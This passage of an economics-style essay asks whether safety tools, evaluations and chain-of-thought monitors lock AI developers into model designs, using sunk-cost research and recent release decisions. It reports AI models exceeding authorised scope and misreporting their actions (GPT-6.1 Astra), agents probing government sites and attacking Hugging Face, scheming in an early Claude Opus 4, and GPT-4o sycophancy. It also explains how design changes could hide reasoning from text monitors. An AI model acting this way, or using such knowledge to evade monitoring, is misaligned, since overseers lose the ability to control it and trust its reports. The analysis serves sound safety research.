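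GPT-OSS was the only model in the mathematics tests with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks. The experiment can't show whether this design caused the failure. If it did, the failure would support premise 2 for changes of design. Within the Llama family, by contrast, a probe for multiple-choice questions scored 94.8% when moved from a model with 1 billion weights to one with 70 billion. A probe trained on the larger model scored 96.0%.

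### Sparse autoencoders and steering directions

A probe is trained to detect one property in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break those activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more computing power than fitting a probe, so more may be wasted when the model changes.

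Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried to move sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones in the same family. They fitted a "stitch", a pair of simple mappings between the two models' activations. The transferred autoencoder translates the larger model's activations into the small model's terms, finds the features there and translates the result back. It worked better than chance but clearly worse than an autoencoder trained on the larger model. When the team used it as a starting point for further training, they reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the stitch.

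If computing power were the only cost, s for sparse autoencoders would be about 0.3 to 0.5. In the earlier choice between designs A and B, the developer switched only if more than two thirds of the safety investment carried over. Probes might meet that condition, but sparse autoencoders would not. The study's models were small and old by 2026 standards, and each pair came from one family, so s could be lower for a new design. The savings also don't include the work of labelling features, though some labels may carry over because features that started from the stitch changed less during training than features that started at random.

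Steering directions, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, transferred less reliably. Directions for making the model answer in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and the results were weaker for instructions about the format of an answer. A developer that relied on steering for safety would have to retest every direction on the new model.

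### Would readable neurons make a new model cheaper to study?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders largely because they believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. Two results cast doubt on this belief. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

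If this holds for frontier models, developers could skip much of the autoencoder training. C would then fall for every model, which would weaken lock-in even if s stayed the same. This saving is plausible but has not been measured. Someone, or more likely an AI system, would still have to label the neurons of each new network and check the labels, because knowing what a neuron does in one network doesn't show what the neuron in the same position does in another. Developers could therefore reuse the labelling software but few of the labels.

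### Evaluation software and the people who use it

Evaluations usually treat the model as a black box. Software gives the model a task, the model acts, and a program or another model scores the result. Moving such a test to a new model mostly means connecting the model and adjusting some settings. For example, ExploitBench is an outside test of whether models can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Anthropic ran it on four of its models using the benchmark's original software, and the system card for Opus 5 lists only a few changes, such as raising the time limit per attempt from 5 hours to 12.

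Companies can also use each other's open-source tests. Anthropic has published its test of political even-handedness, which consists of 1,350 pairs of requests, so rivals can run it without building their own. Anthropic also compares Claude with other developers' models on its Transparency Hub, using a shared benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The experience staff gain in interpreting the results is harder to share.

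Staff who change employers take their general skills with them. Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2024 paper on training sparse autoencoders, moved to Anthropic that year. Knowing how to train and evaluate sparse autoencoders is useful at either company, but familiarity with OpenAI's unreleased models is presumably much less useful at Anthropic. No study cited here measures how long an experienced evaluator needs to become familiar with a new model.

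### Evaluations that wear out

Wear is the value an asset loses over time even if its owner never moves it to another model, which makes it different from specificity. For example, an evaluation can work equally well with every model and still become useless within a year.

Capability tests lose their usefulness when models pass them. Anthropic used to run a set of automated research tasks to rule out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI development, since a model that failed them clearly lacked the necessary abilities. Opus 5 beat the best human standards on all but two of the tasks, so the company no longer relies on them and reports the scores only for comparison. It also dropped CyberGym, a cybersecurity test on which the best models get nearly full marks. Sometimes a test can be made harder with little effort, as when Anthropic revised a task about speeding up the training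 of a language model by starting from code that was already optimised.

As these tests lost value, Anthropic came to rely more on judgement. The most important factor in its decision on Opus 5 was that staff had used the model extensively and didn't find it close to replacing senior researchers. Experience using a model is more specific to that model than an automated test is, so safety work can shift towards more specific assets as tests lose value. However, staff may need only a few weeks of use to gain this experience.

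The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks, which test whether models can break into computer systems, can be reused across developers' models but quickly become too easy for new ones. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. By 1 December, the institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised that network.

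The models had advantages: their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The institute could correct the error and add defenders, which might make the network useful again. Even without those changes, the institute can use the network to distinguish weaker models or compare strong ones by cost (GPT-6.2 Astra's median was $168), but can no longer use it to show that the strongest models are unable to break in.

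A test also loses value when models recognise it as a test, because they may behave differently when they think no real harm can follow. Anthropic found elevated levels of this recognition in Opus 5, but thought it unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. It responded mainly by testing in real software environments, using its own code and scenarios from real sessions. These tests should work with any model inside the company, but they would be hard to sell or lend to anyone else.

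It is sometimes hard to tell whether a safety investment has worn out or was specific to older models. The AI security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on earlier Claude models. On coding tasks, 58% of its attempts succeeded against Haiku 4.5, but fewer than 0.1% succeeded against Haiku 5.5. The new model may be more robust, or the attacker may have learned tricks that work only on older models. On the shared prompt-injection benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% to 7.1%, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from greater robustness.

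### Why short-lived assets bind only briefly

Suppose a set of evaluations is worth 60 units more with the present model family than with any other, and its value falls evenly to zero over ten months. A developer loses 60 units by switching families immediately, 30 by switching after five months, and nothing by switching after ten. A short-lived asset therefore cannot discourage switching for long, however specific it is to one model family. It can still affect a decision made soon after the investment, as release decisions often are.

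A developer that instead renews a tenth of its tests every month always owns a stock that is about half worn, so it always has roughly 30 to lose. But if it expects to change model families in ten months, it can stop renewing the tests that only the old family can use. Lock-in through short-lived assets therefore mostly affects developers that must switch unexpectedly, for instance because of a safety problem. Longer-lived tools, such as a labelled map of one network's features, are harder to plan around in this way.

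### Harada's model of specific investments that become general

So far s has been fixed for each tool. Harada (2026), in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, models how s might rise. In the model, a firm builds up a stock K of specific capital, part of which wears out each period. Once K passes a threshold, the know-how in it becomes useful elsewhere, even if the physical assets remain specific. One of Harada's historical examples is the American machine tool industry, which began inside textile firms and later served many industries.

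Before the threshold, the specific capital earns AK − bK² per period, where A and b are constants, and the firm keeps a share β of that. If m is the cost per period of maintaining one unit of the stock, the firm does best with

K* = (βA − m) / (2βb)

Suppose A = 10, b = 1 and m = 2. A firm that keeps all the returns (β = 1) builds a stock of 4, while one that shares half of them with a trading partner (β = 0.5) builds only 3. If the threshold is 3.5, only the first firm crosses it, and it may not have foreseen the wider use. Harada finds that trading with other firms can be better than doing everything in-house if firms foresee the wider uses and those uses are valuable enough.

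AI developers that build safety tools for their own models resemble the firm with β = 1 in Harada's model, although this comparison is an inference and not one of the model's applications. The model also links how specific investments are to how quickly they wear out. If the stock wears out twice as fast, m doubles to 4 and even the firm that keeps everything builds only 3, so it never reaches the threshold. Investments that wear out quickly, as many evaluations do, may therefore be less likely to produce general methods.

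Harada shows how safety tools could become more general, but assumes that a threshold exists and does not calibrate the model with data. The analysis therefore gives no reason to think that a particular tool will become more general. Anthropic developed its cyber safeguards for its strongest models and then extended them to a cheaper one. This seems to fit Harada's account, but text filters may never have been very specific to one AI model, which would explain it equally well and more simply.

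### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 looks mostly false for changes within a model family, at least for the tools researchers have measured. These tools often stop working properly after an update, but refitting them usually costs much less than building them. The premise is more plausible for a change of design, though the evidence is limited to a few experiments on open models. The table leaves out monitors that read a model's written reasoning, which depend on the model continuing to reason in readable text.

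| Investment | What carries over | What the developer loses or must redo | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour specifications | Nearly all of the text | Passages on new abilities | Good within Anthropic; no cost figures |
| Alignment training | Prompts, example answers, graders | The training run and most scores of old answers | Mostly reasoning; *SafeGene* covers one family at a time |
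| Text filters | Rules, training data and probably the filter | Testing and some tuning | Good on reuse at Anthropic; none on cost |
| Probes, same family | Labelled data and often the probe itself | The threshold and sometimes the mapping | Good for small open models |
| Probes, independent models | About 85% of the advantage over guessing in safety tests | Accuracy, sometimes nearly all of it | Fair; one study with mixed results |
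| Sparse autoencoders | 30% to 50% of the training computation | The rest of the training and many labels | Fair; small models within one family |
| Steering directions | Some directions | Directions that fail on the new model | Weak; mainly one language task |
| Evaluation software | Nearly all of it, even between companies | Connections and settings; wear is the larger loss | Good on reuse; few cost figures |
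| Staff | General skill | Familiarity with one model | Weak; no measurements |

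## Sunk costs and the decision to release a model

By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it has already paid for most of the training, tests and safeguards. Some of that work may be useful for another model, depending on its specificity. Separately, the usual view in economics is that the amount already spent should not affect the decision, because no choice can change past costs. A sensible comparison therefore includes only future costs and benefits. Someone who stays with an option because of what it has already cost commits the sunk-cost fallacy.

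### A worked example

Suppose a developer can release model A or model B, but not both. It has spent 80 on A's safety and nothing on B's.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already spent on safety | 80 | 0 |
| Expected earnings | 100 | 130 |
| Safety work still to pay for | 10 | 50 |
| Net value from now on | 90 | 80 |
| Expected loss that late tests reveal | 15 | 0 |
| Net value after the tests | 75 | 80 |

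The developer should choose A before the late tests, because less remains to be done, and B after them. Neither calculation includes the 80.

Counting the 80 could mislead the developer in either direction. After the tests, A trails B by only 5, so an executive who counts just 7% of the 80 as a loss from choosing B would go back to A. Before the tests, another executive might subtract the whole 80 from A's value, get a net value of 10 and drop A, the better model at that point. A small bias can change a decision only when the options are close, as they are here after the tests.

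The rule also doesn't specify whose losses to count. The 15 includes only the losses the developer itself expects from lawsuits, repairs and departing customers. If A's faults would cost the public another 200, a developer that considers only its own finances will leave out that 200, even if it correctly ignores sunk costs.

### When past spending matters

Past spending matters when it changes something about the future, most obviously by getting work done. The 80 already spent on A cut what it still needs from 90 to 10. If the developer had spent nothing on either model, B would be the better choice, 80 to 10. Choosing A before the late tests is therefore lock-in without the sunk cost fallacy.

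McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people often have good reasons to respond to sunk costs. One reason is that past spending gives information about the remaining cost. If a team has spent 80 on a problem without solving it, the problem may be harder than the team thought, and its estimate that 10 more will be enough may be too low. In other projects, a long effort is a sign that the work is almost finished.

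Reputation can also affect the decision to abandon a project. If a company often abandons projects, partners and staff may put less into the next one. For an AI developer, though, reputation could be a reason to shelve a model that fails its tests, because doing so may earn the trust of customers and regulators.

The remaining reason McAfee and colleagues give is limited money and time. Suppose the developer in the example has only 40 left and cannot borrow. Because of its past spending, it can't afford the 50 that B, the safer alternative, needs, so it has to choose between A, now worth 75, and releasing nothing. This reason is uncomfortable for anyone who wants developers to hold back, because it makes a flawed release sensible for the company.

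### The value of waiting

The calculations so far assume that the developer must decide now. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, showed that the option to wait has value when a step is hard to reverse and new information is expected. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now has a net present value of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net present value of about $773, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable.

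The same reasoning applies to model A. Suppose its expected loss of 15 comes from a 10% chance of a fault that would cost 150, and a further test could reveal whether A has the fault. The test costs 5 in computing power and lost time. With probability 0.9 it clears A, which is then worth 90, and otherwise the developer turns to B, worth 80:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80 − 5 = 84

This is better than releasing B immediately for 80 or A for 75. The test would be worth running at any price up to 9.

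Delaying a model's release is most valuable when the release can't be reversed, as with published weights. A developer that offers a model only through its own app can withdraw it within hours, although this doesn't undo harm already done. Abandoning a project can also be hard to reverse. If the team would disperse and take its knowledge with it, a company may have good reason to continue an unpromising project for a while, even though this can look like the sunk-cost fallacy to an outsider.

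### What experiments have found

Arkes and Blumer ran the classic sunk-cost experiments (*The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, 1985). In one, a university theatre sold season tickets to 60 people, who were charged $15 (the full price), $13 or $8 at random. In the first half of the season, those who paid full price went to 4.1 plays on average, while those who got a discount went to about 3.3. The difference had largely disappeared in the second half.

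Another of their experiments is closer to a release decision. Participants imagined running a company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on developing a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a better one. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) chose to spend the remaining $1 million. When the question mentioned no earlier spending and asked about using $1 million to develop such a plane, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because people may doubt that $1 million can develop a whole plane. Also, nobody in the experiment stood to lose real money.

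Later work usually finds the effect, but it is often smaller. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Richard Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) asked 6,344 people in 36 samples how likely they would be to go to a football game in freezing weather. Some imagined they had paid for the ticket, others that it was free. Imagining they had paid raised people's average answer by roughly 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the "paid" group would be keener to go than one from the "free" group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if payment made no difference.

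The sunk cost effect can persist when the stakes are real. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) had participants work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one better in every respect. Even so, 23% kept the worse ticket. The researchers attributed about a third of this to people's general reluctance to part with what they own.

Other studies found little or no sunk-cost effect. For *Searching for the Sunk Cost Fallacy* (2007), Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues built a computer game in which players paid to reach an island and then decided how long to dig for treasure there. Players prone to the fallacy should stay longer on islands that cost more to reach, but the effect was small and erratic across nine variations of the game. For *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro sold a water purifier door to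 door in Zambia and gave some households a surprise discount after they had agreed to buy. The design resembles that of the theatre experiment, but the households that paid more were not consistently more likely to use the product.

Two meta-analyses, which pool many studies, support a sunk-cost effect on average. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) found that sunk costs are among the conditions that make people persist with a failing course of action. *On the Sunk-Cost Effect in Economic Decision-Making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2015) distinguishes decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about putting more money into an unfinished project. A release decision can involve either. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, so pooled averages probably overstate the effect somewhat.

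### Evidence from companies

The best evidence on large firms comes from *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025). Some companies buy others by promising a fixed number of their own shares, so the dollar price of the deal changes with the stock market between signing and completion. A general rise in the market makes the purchase more expensive by chance and is weak evidence of the acquired business's quality, so it should not affect whether the buyer later sells that business.

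Guenzel compared deals at the 75th percentile of these chance price changes with deals at the 25th, and found that buyers later sold the costlier businesses at a rate 8% to 9% lower. This distortion was concentrated in years when the chief executive who had made the deal was still in office.

An experiment in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) suggests why the executive matters. Business students were asked to divide research funds between two divisions of a company. Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million in the next round, while students who had inherited the same failure gave it about $9 million. People seem to keep investing as much to defend their own judgement as to recover the money.

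### Applying the evidence to AI developers

The setting of Guenzel's study is the closest match to a frontier developer's, because experienced executives made decisions involving large sums. But a company may take years to decide whether to sell a subsidiary, while a developer may take weeks to decide on a release, following a specific test result. If AI companies have a similar bias, a reasonable guess is that it is mild on average and matters mainly in close decisions.

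Any sunk cost pressure to release a model would come mostly from spending on capabilities. Safety's share of research compute was only about 6% in Anthropic's July snapshot. An executive reluctant to write off a model is probably thinking of the whole training run, and the safety budget adds little to that reluctance. This weakens the case that safety investments in particular push developers towards release through the sunk cost fallacy.

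The findings on personal responsibility suggest that someone other than the person who approved the training run should decide on the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published safety framework, only partly separates these roles. A group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But the company's leadership, which presumably approved the spending, makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendations.

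Researchers could adapt Guenzel's method if a developer gave them access to its records. Hardware failures and swings in the price of computing power make some training runs more expensive than planned, for reasons unrelated to how safe the model is. If the developer shelved those models less often than others with equally bad test results, the sunk cost fallacy would be the natural explanation.

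### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On Monday 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), OpenAI had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks that the model handles without human help.

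The trouble appeared in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stays within what the user has authorised, and the other whether it accurately reports what it has done. A model that fails both might exceed its instructions and then hide that it did.

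AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Jain's statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The two are probably related, since a persistent model may try to get around prohibitions as well as other obstacles.

GPT-6.1 was held to a fairly high standard. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 did worse than Astra in this area, but it may still have been no worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, also says in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

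AP reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that the company would not release it. Cancelling a model means writing off any investment the company cannot reuse, which it could still earn back after a delay.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Mowshowitz notes in the newsletter *AI #195*. The version number alone doesn't show whether OpenAI repaired GPT-6.1 or trained the new model separately. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. The UK AI Security Institute's December results concern the model's hacking ability, so they don't show whether it stays within its authorised scope in ordinary use.

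### The training pause of the week before

On Friday 25 September, three days before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

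OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Condon counts this pause as the company's second in three months. The first followed a July evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

A pause usually wastes little work, because developers save copies of a model's weights during training and can resume from the last one. OpenAI could probably use the chips to serve paying customers in the meantime. Two weeks earlier, it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its computing capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI mainly lost time in the pause and gained a chance to install better safeguards before going further, which is the kind of exchange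 Dixit and Pindyck describe.

The summer's events also show a limit to premise 1, the claim that much safety spending is sunk. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to produce the model answers it covers. The figure comes from a company blog post of 18 August, summarised by Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

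OpenAI pays that 20% again with every run, and can avoid it by not starting the run. When the company decides whether to resume training, it should therefore count the cost of monitoring as a future cost. Only the work of building the monitors is sunk. Premise 1 holds for any cost the developer has already paid, but much of the cost of oversight seems to lie in the future. These future costs can't lock a developer in, and may even encourage it to switch to a model that is cheaper to monitor.

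### Did the money already spent matter?

For GPT-6.1, premise 1 is almost certainly true. OpenAI could not recover the computing power and staff time used to train and test the model, yet it held the model back. If past spending had determined the decision, the company would have looked for a way to keep the October date. It could have pointed out that the model was only somewhat worse than one released a few weeks earlier. It could also have offered GPT-6.1 to a small group first, as it had done with GPT-6 Astra, or made a quick fix and rerun the two evaluations until the scores were good enough.

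This one decision by OpenAI is evidence against a strong sunk-cost effect, but it is almost no evidence for or against a weak one. Suppose an unbiased developer would shelve a model with these results half the time. A bias as large as the one Guenzel found would lower that to about 46%, so OpenAI's choice is nearly as likely with that bias as without it.

The decision is an even poorer test of premise 4, that developers weigh the value they would destroy by changing course. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably destroyed little of the value of OpenAI's safety investments. The filters and monitors for the Astra models still protected GPT-6 Astra, and most tools can be used on a closely related model with some changes. The evaluations had already been useful in finding the problem. If the loss was that small, OpenAI would have made the same decision whether or not it considers such losses. A proper test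 would need a developer with a lot of safety investment to lose and a comparable reason to stop.

### Other explanations

The simplest explanation may be that a successor was nearly ready. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and GPT-6.2 came out in November, so OpenAI gave up only the extra earnings from a somewhat better model for perhaps a month or two. In the worked example, this corresponds to a model B that needs much less than 50 of further work. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew in September how soon GPT-6.2 would be ready, but it is hard to believe that the company had no idea.

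Repairing GPT-6.1, by contrast, might have cost more than it seemed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns in the Science Media Centre collection that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the underlying problem. OpenAI would have needed evidence that an improvement held beyond those tests. The remaining cost of repair, the 10 that model A "still needs", is the least certain number in this kind of calculation.

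Public pressure was intense. Former researchers had issued widely shared warnings, employees had resigned, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other developers, according to Siddiqui. The news about GPT-6.1 came three days after OpenAI had disclosed the incidents on government websites and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have been unusually embarrassing that October. That embarrassment would have been a future cost, so weighing it is consistent with the rule about sunk costs. But the decision may not show how OpenAI would behave under less pressure.

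OpenAI had also partly committed itself in advance. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announced on 9 September that the company had introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider use by its own staff. Lehane added that OpenAI would slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Breaking that promise within three weeks would have harmed OpenAI. However, Jain's statement mentions a bar but not the rule behind it, and Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as seemingly unilateral.

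A more cynical explanation is that the model was disappointing and its developer used safety as an excuse. Some online commentators had raised this possibility about the August pause, and Liu notes that outsiders can hardly tell such an excuse from a real safety concern. It seems less likely for GPT-6.1, because OpenAI expected a clear gain in ability and admitting that a new model is more deceptive than the last one could itself hurt the company's reputation. However, OpenAI confirmed the story only after the *Wall Street Journal* had broken it.

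OpenAI, however, had good financial reason to release whatever it could sell. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were unhappy. This financial pressure makes the decision somewhat more impressive, whatever the motive.

On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would move some decisions to earlier in a run, when the developer has sunk less money and the sunk cost fallacy, however strong it is, would have less effect.

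### Models released despite warnings

GPT-6 Astra is a partial counterexample from the same month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the model's development in August because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later but limited the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than before, although OpenAI considered it the company's most aligned model to date. Sunk costs could have contributed to the release, but an honest weighing of future benefits and risks would explain it equally well.

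In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers now had days to evaluate new OpenAI models, whereas some had spent six months on GPT-4. Both reports describe pressure from deadlines and competitors, and neither describes executives who wanted to justify past spending on safety. Shortening tests also means investing less in safety, so it is hard to blame these cases on too much safety investment.

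OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a better-documented example. Some expert testers felt the new version's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because automated evaluations and small trials with users looked good. The model turned out to flatter users and agree with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company attributes the mistake to giving favourable numbers more weight than the testers' misgivings. A sunk-cost explanation also fits poorly with the quick withdrawal, because the company had by then spent even more on the update.

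The evaluation group Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025, according to the model's system card. A developer influenced by sunk costs might repair a model it should abandon, but a developer that ignored past spending would also repair the model if the remaining work cost little enough. Determining whether sunk costs influenced Anthropic would require its estimates, at the time, of what the repair would cost and what the next best model was worth.

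## Lock-in to a model design through oversight tools

According to premise 3 of the lock-in argument, even a developer that ignores sunk costs destroys value by switching models. The loss looks small when the models are similar, since staff can refit probes and reuse filters. It should be largest when a new design removes something the developer's monitors need. The clearest candidate is the reasoning that today's models write out before they act.

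### Switching costs, habit and preference

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, treats a switching cost as an investment that a buyer has made for one seller and would have to repeat for another, such as equipment or just the time spent learning how a product works. A switching cost is therefore asset specificity as it affects a buyer who is considering leaving. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, add that such costs can bind customers, and sometimes whole markets, to early choices, making it harder to move when another supplier becomes more efficient. For a developer choosing between model designs, the switching cost is the term (1 − s) × C in the earlier formula.

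Lock-in can also build up across many users, even when each one chooses sensibly. Brian Arthur gives an example in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) of two technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. Everyone picks A because it is worth more each time someone chooses, so B never gets the adoptions that would improve it. After 50 adoptions A is worth 15, whereas B would have been worth 19 after the same number.

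Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) tells a similar story about the typewriter keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew them, typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines, and retraining people was harder than altering typewriters. Economists still disagree about how often such lock-in happens. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much better, and *Unlocking Technology* (Spulber, 2008) criticises the broader claim that markets get locked in to technologies. The dispute matters less for a developer that builds its own monitors, because it doesn't have to wait for other users to switch and so faces only an ordinary switching cost.

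A developer may keep an old design for reasons other than lock-in. Suppose design B would earn a developer 10 more than design A, which it already uses. If moving to B costs 30, the developer is locked in. If moving costs 5 and it still stays, the explanation is habit, or perhaps staff who dislike change. If B would earn 10 less than A even for a developer starting from nothing, the developer has good reason to prefer A. Its conduct looks the same in all three cases, so an outsider needs to know the costs and earnings to tell them apart.

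### Monitors that depend on readable reasoning

Most frontier models reason in writing, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or use a tool. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags anything suspicious so that the system can block an action or a person can investigate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere, called this a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect and fragile one.

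A model's written chain of thought contains real reasoning partly because of how current networks compute. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing up through a fixed stack of layers for each one. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes, so a long enough chain of steps, each building on the last, must pass through the text. On hard tasks the model needs this text as working memory, much as most people need paper for long division. On easier tasks it may still write out its reasoning, which is useful to a monitor but less dependable.

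People can usually follow a model's written reasoning because models learned to write from human language. Korbak and colleagues warn that further training could change that. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results does not specifically encourage legible reasoning, and rewarding the reasoning for looking good may make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its decision.

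A change of design could let a model do more of its reasoning in activations, where a monitor that reads text cannot follow it. Suppose a network has 80 layers, so it can take at most 80 steps in a row before it writes the next token. A new design that runs 40 of those layers four times can take 200 (the other 40, plus 4 × 40). In the extreme case, a model would not need to write out any of its reasoning.

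The monitors' specificity is unusual because they read only text. s is close to 1 for a new model of the current kind, but it could fall close to 0 for a model that reasons without writing it out. A developer could keep most of the monitors' value through several model families, then lose most of it with one design change.

Some monitors depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with five successive stages: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human review. Probes don't need written reasoning, although staff would have to refit them. Monitors that watch only a model's actions, such as the commands it runs, would also keep working if that reasoning disappeared. But Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that monitors worked better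 when they read the reasoning than when they watched actions alone.

### Measuring readability and paying for it

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring the part that comes from written reasoning by scoring the text on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer). Any capable language model can do the scoring from a published prompt, so a developer can cheaply check whether a new training method or design has lowered the scores.

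OpenAI built a larger set of tests for a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. The paper also roughly describes the cost of keeping a model's reasoning readable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, keeping about the same ability while seeing more of the reasoning. The developer would pay for extra computing power every time anyone used the model. Like the cost of running the monitors, this is a future cost, so it doesn't lock the developer in.

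In 2025 the OpenAI team found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale the company then used. By November 2026 the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines, among other things, how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. They got better at this with some architecture changes and as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pretraining aims almost entirely to lower perplexity. The researchers call their measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

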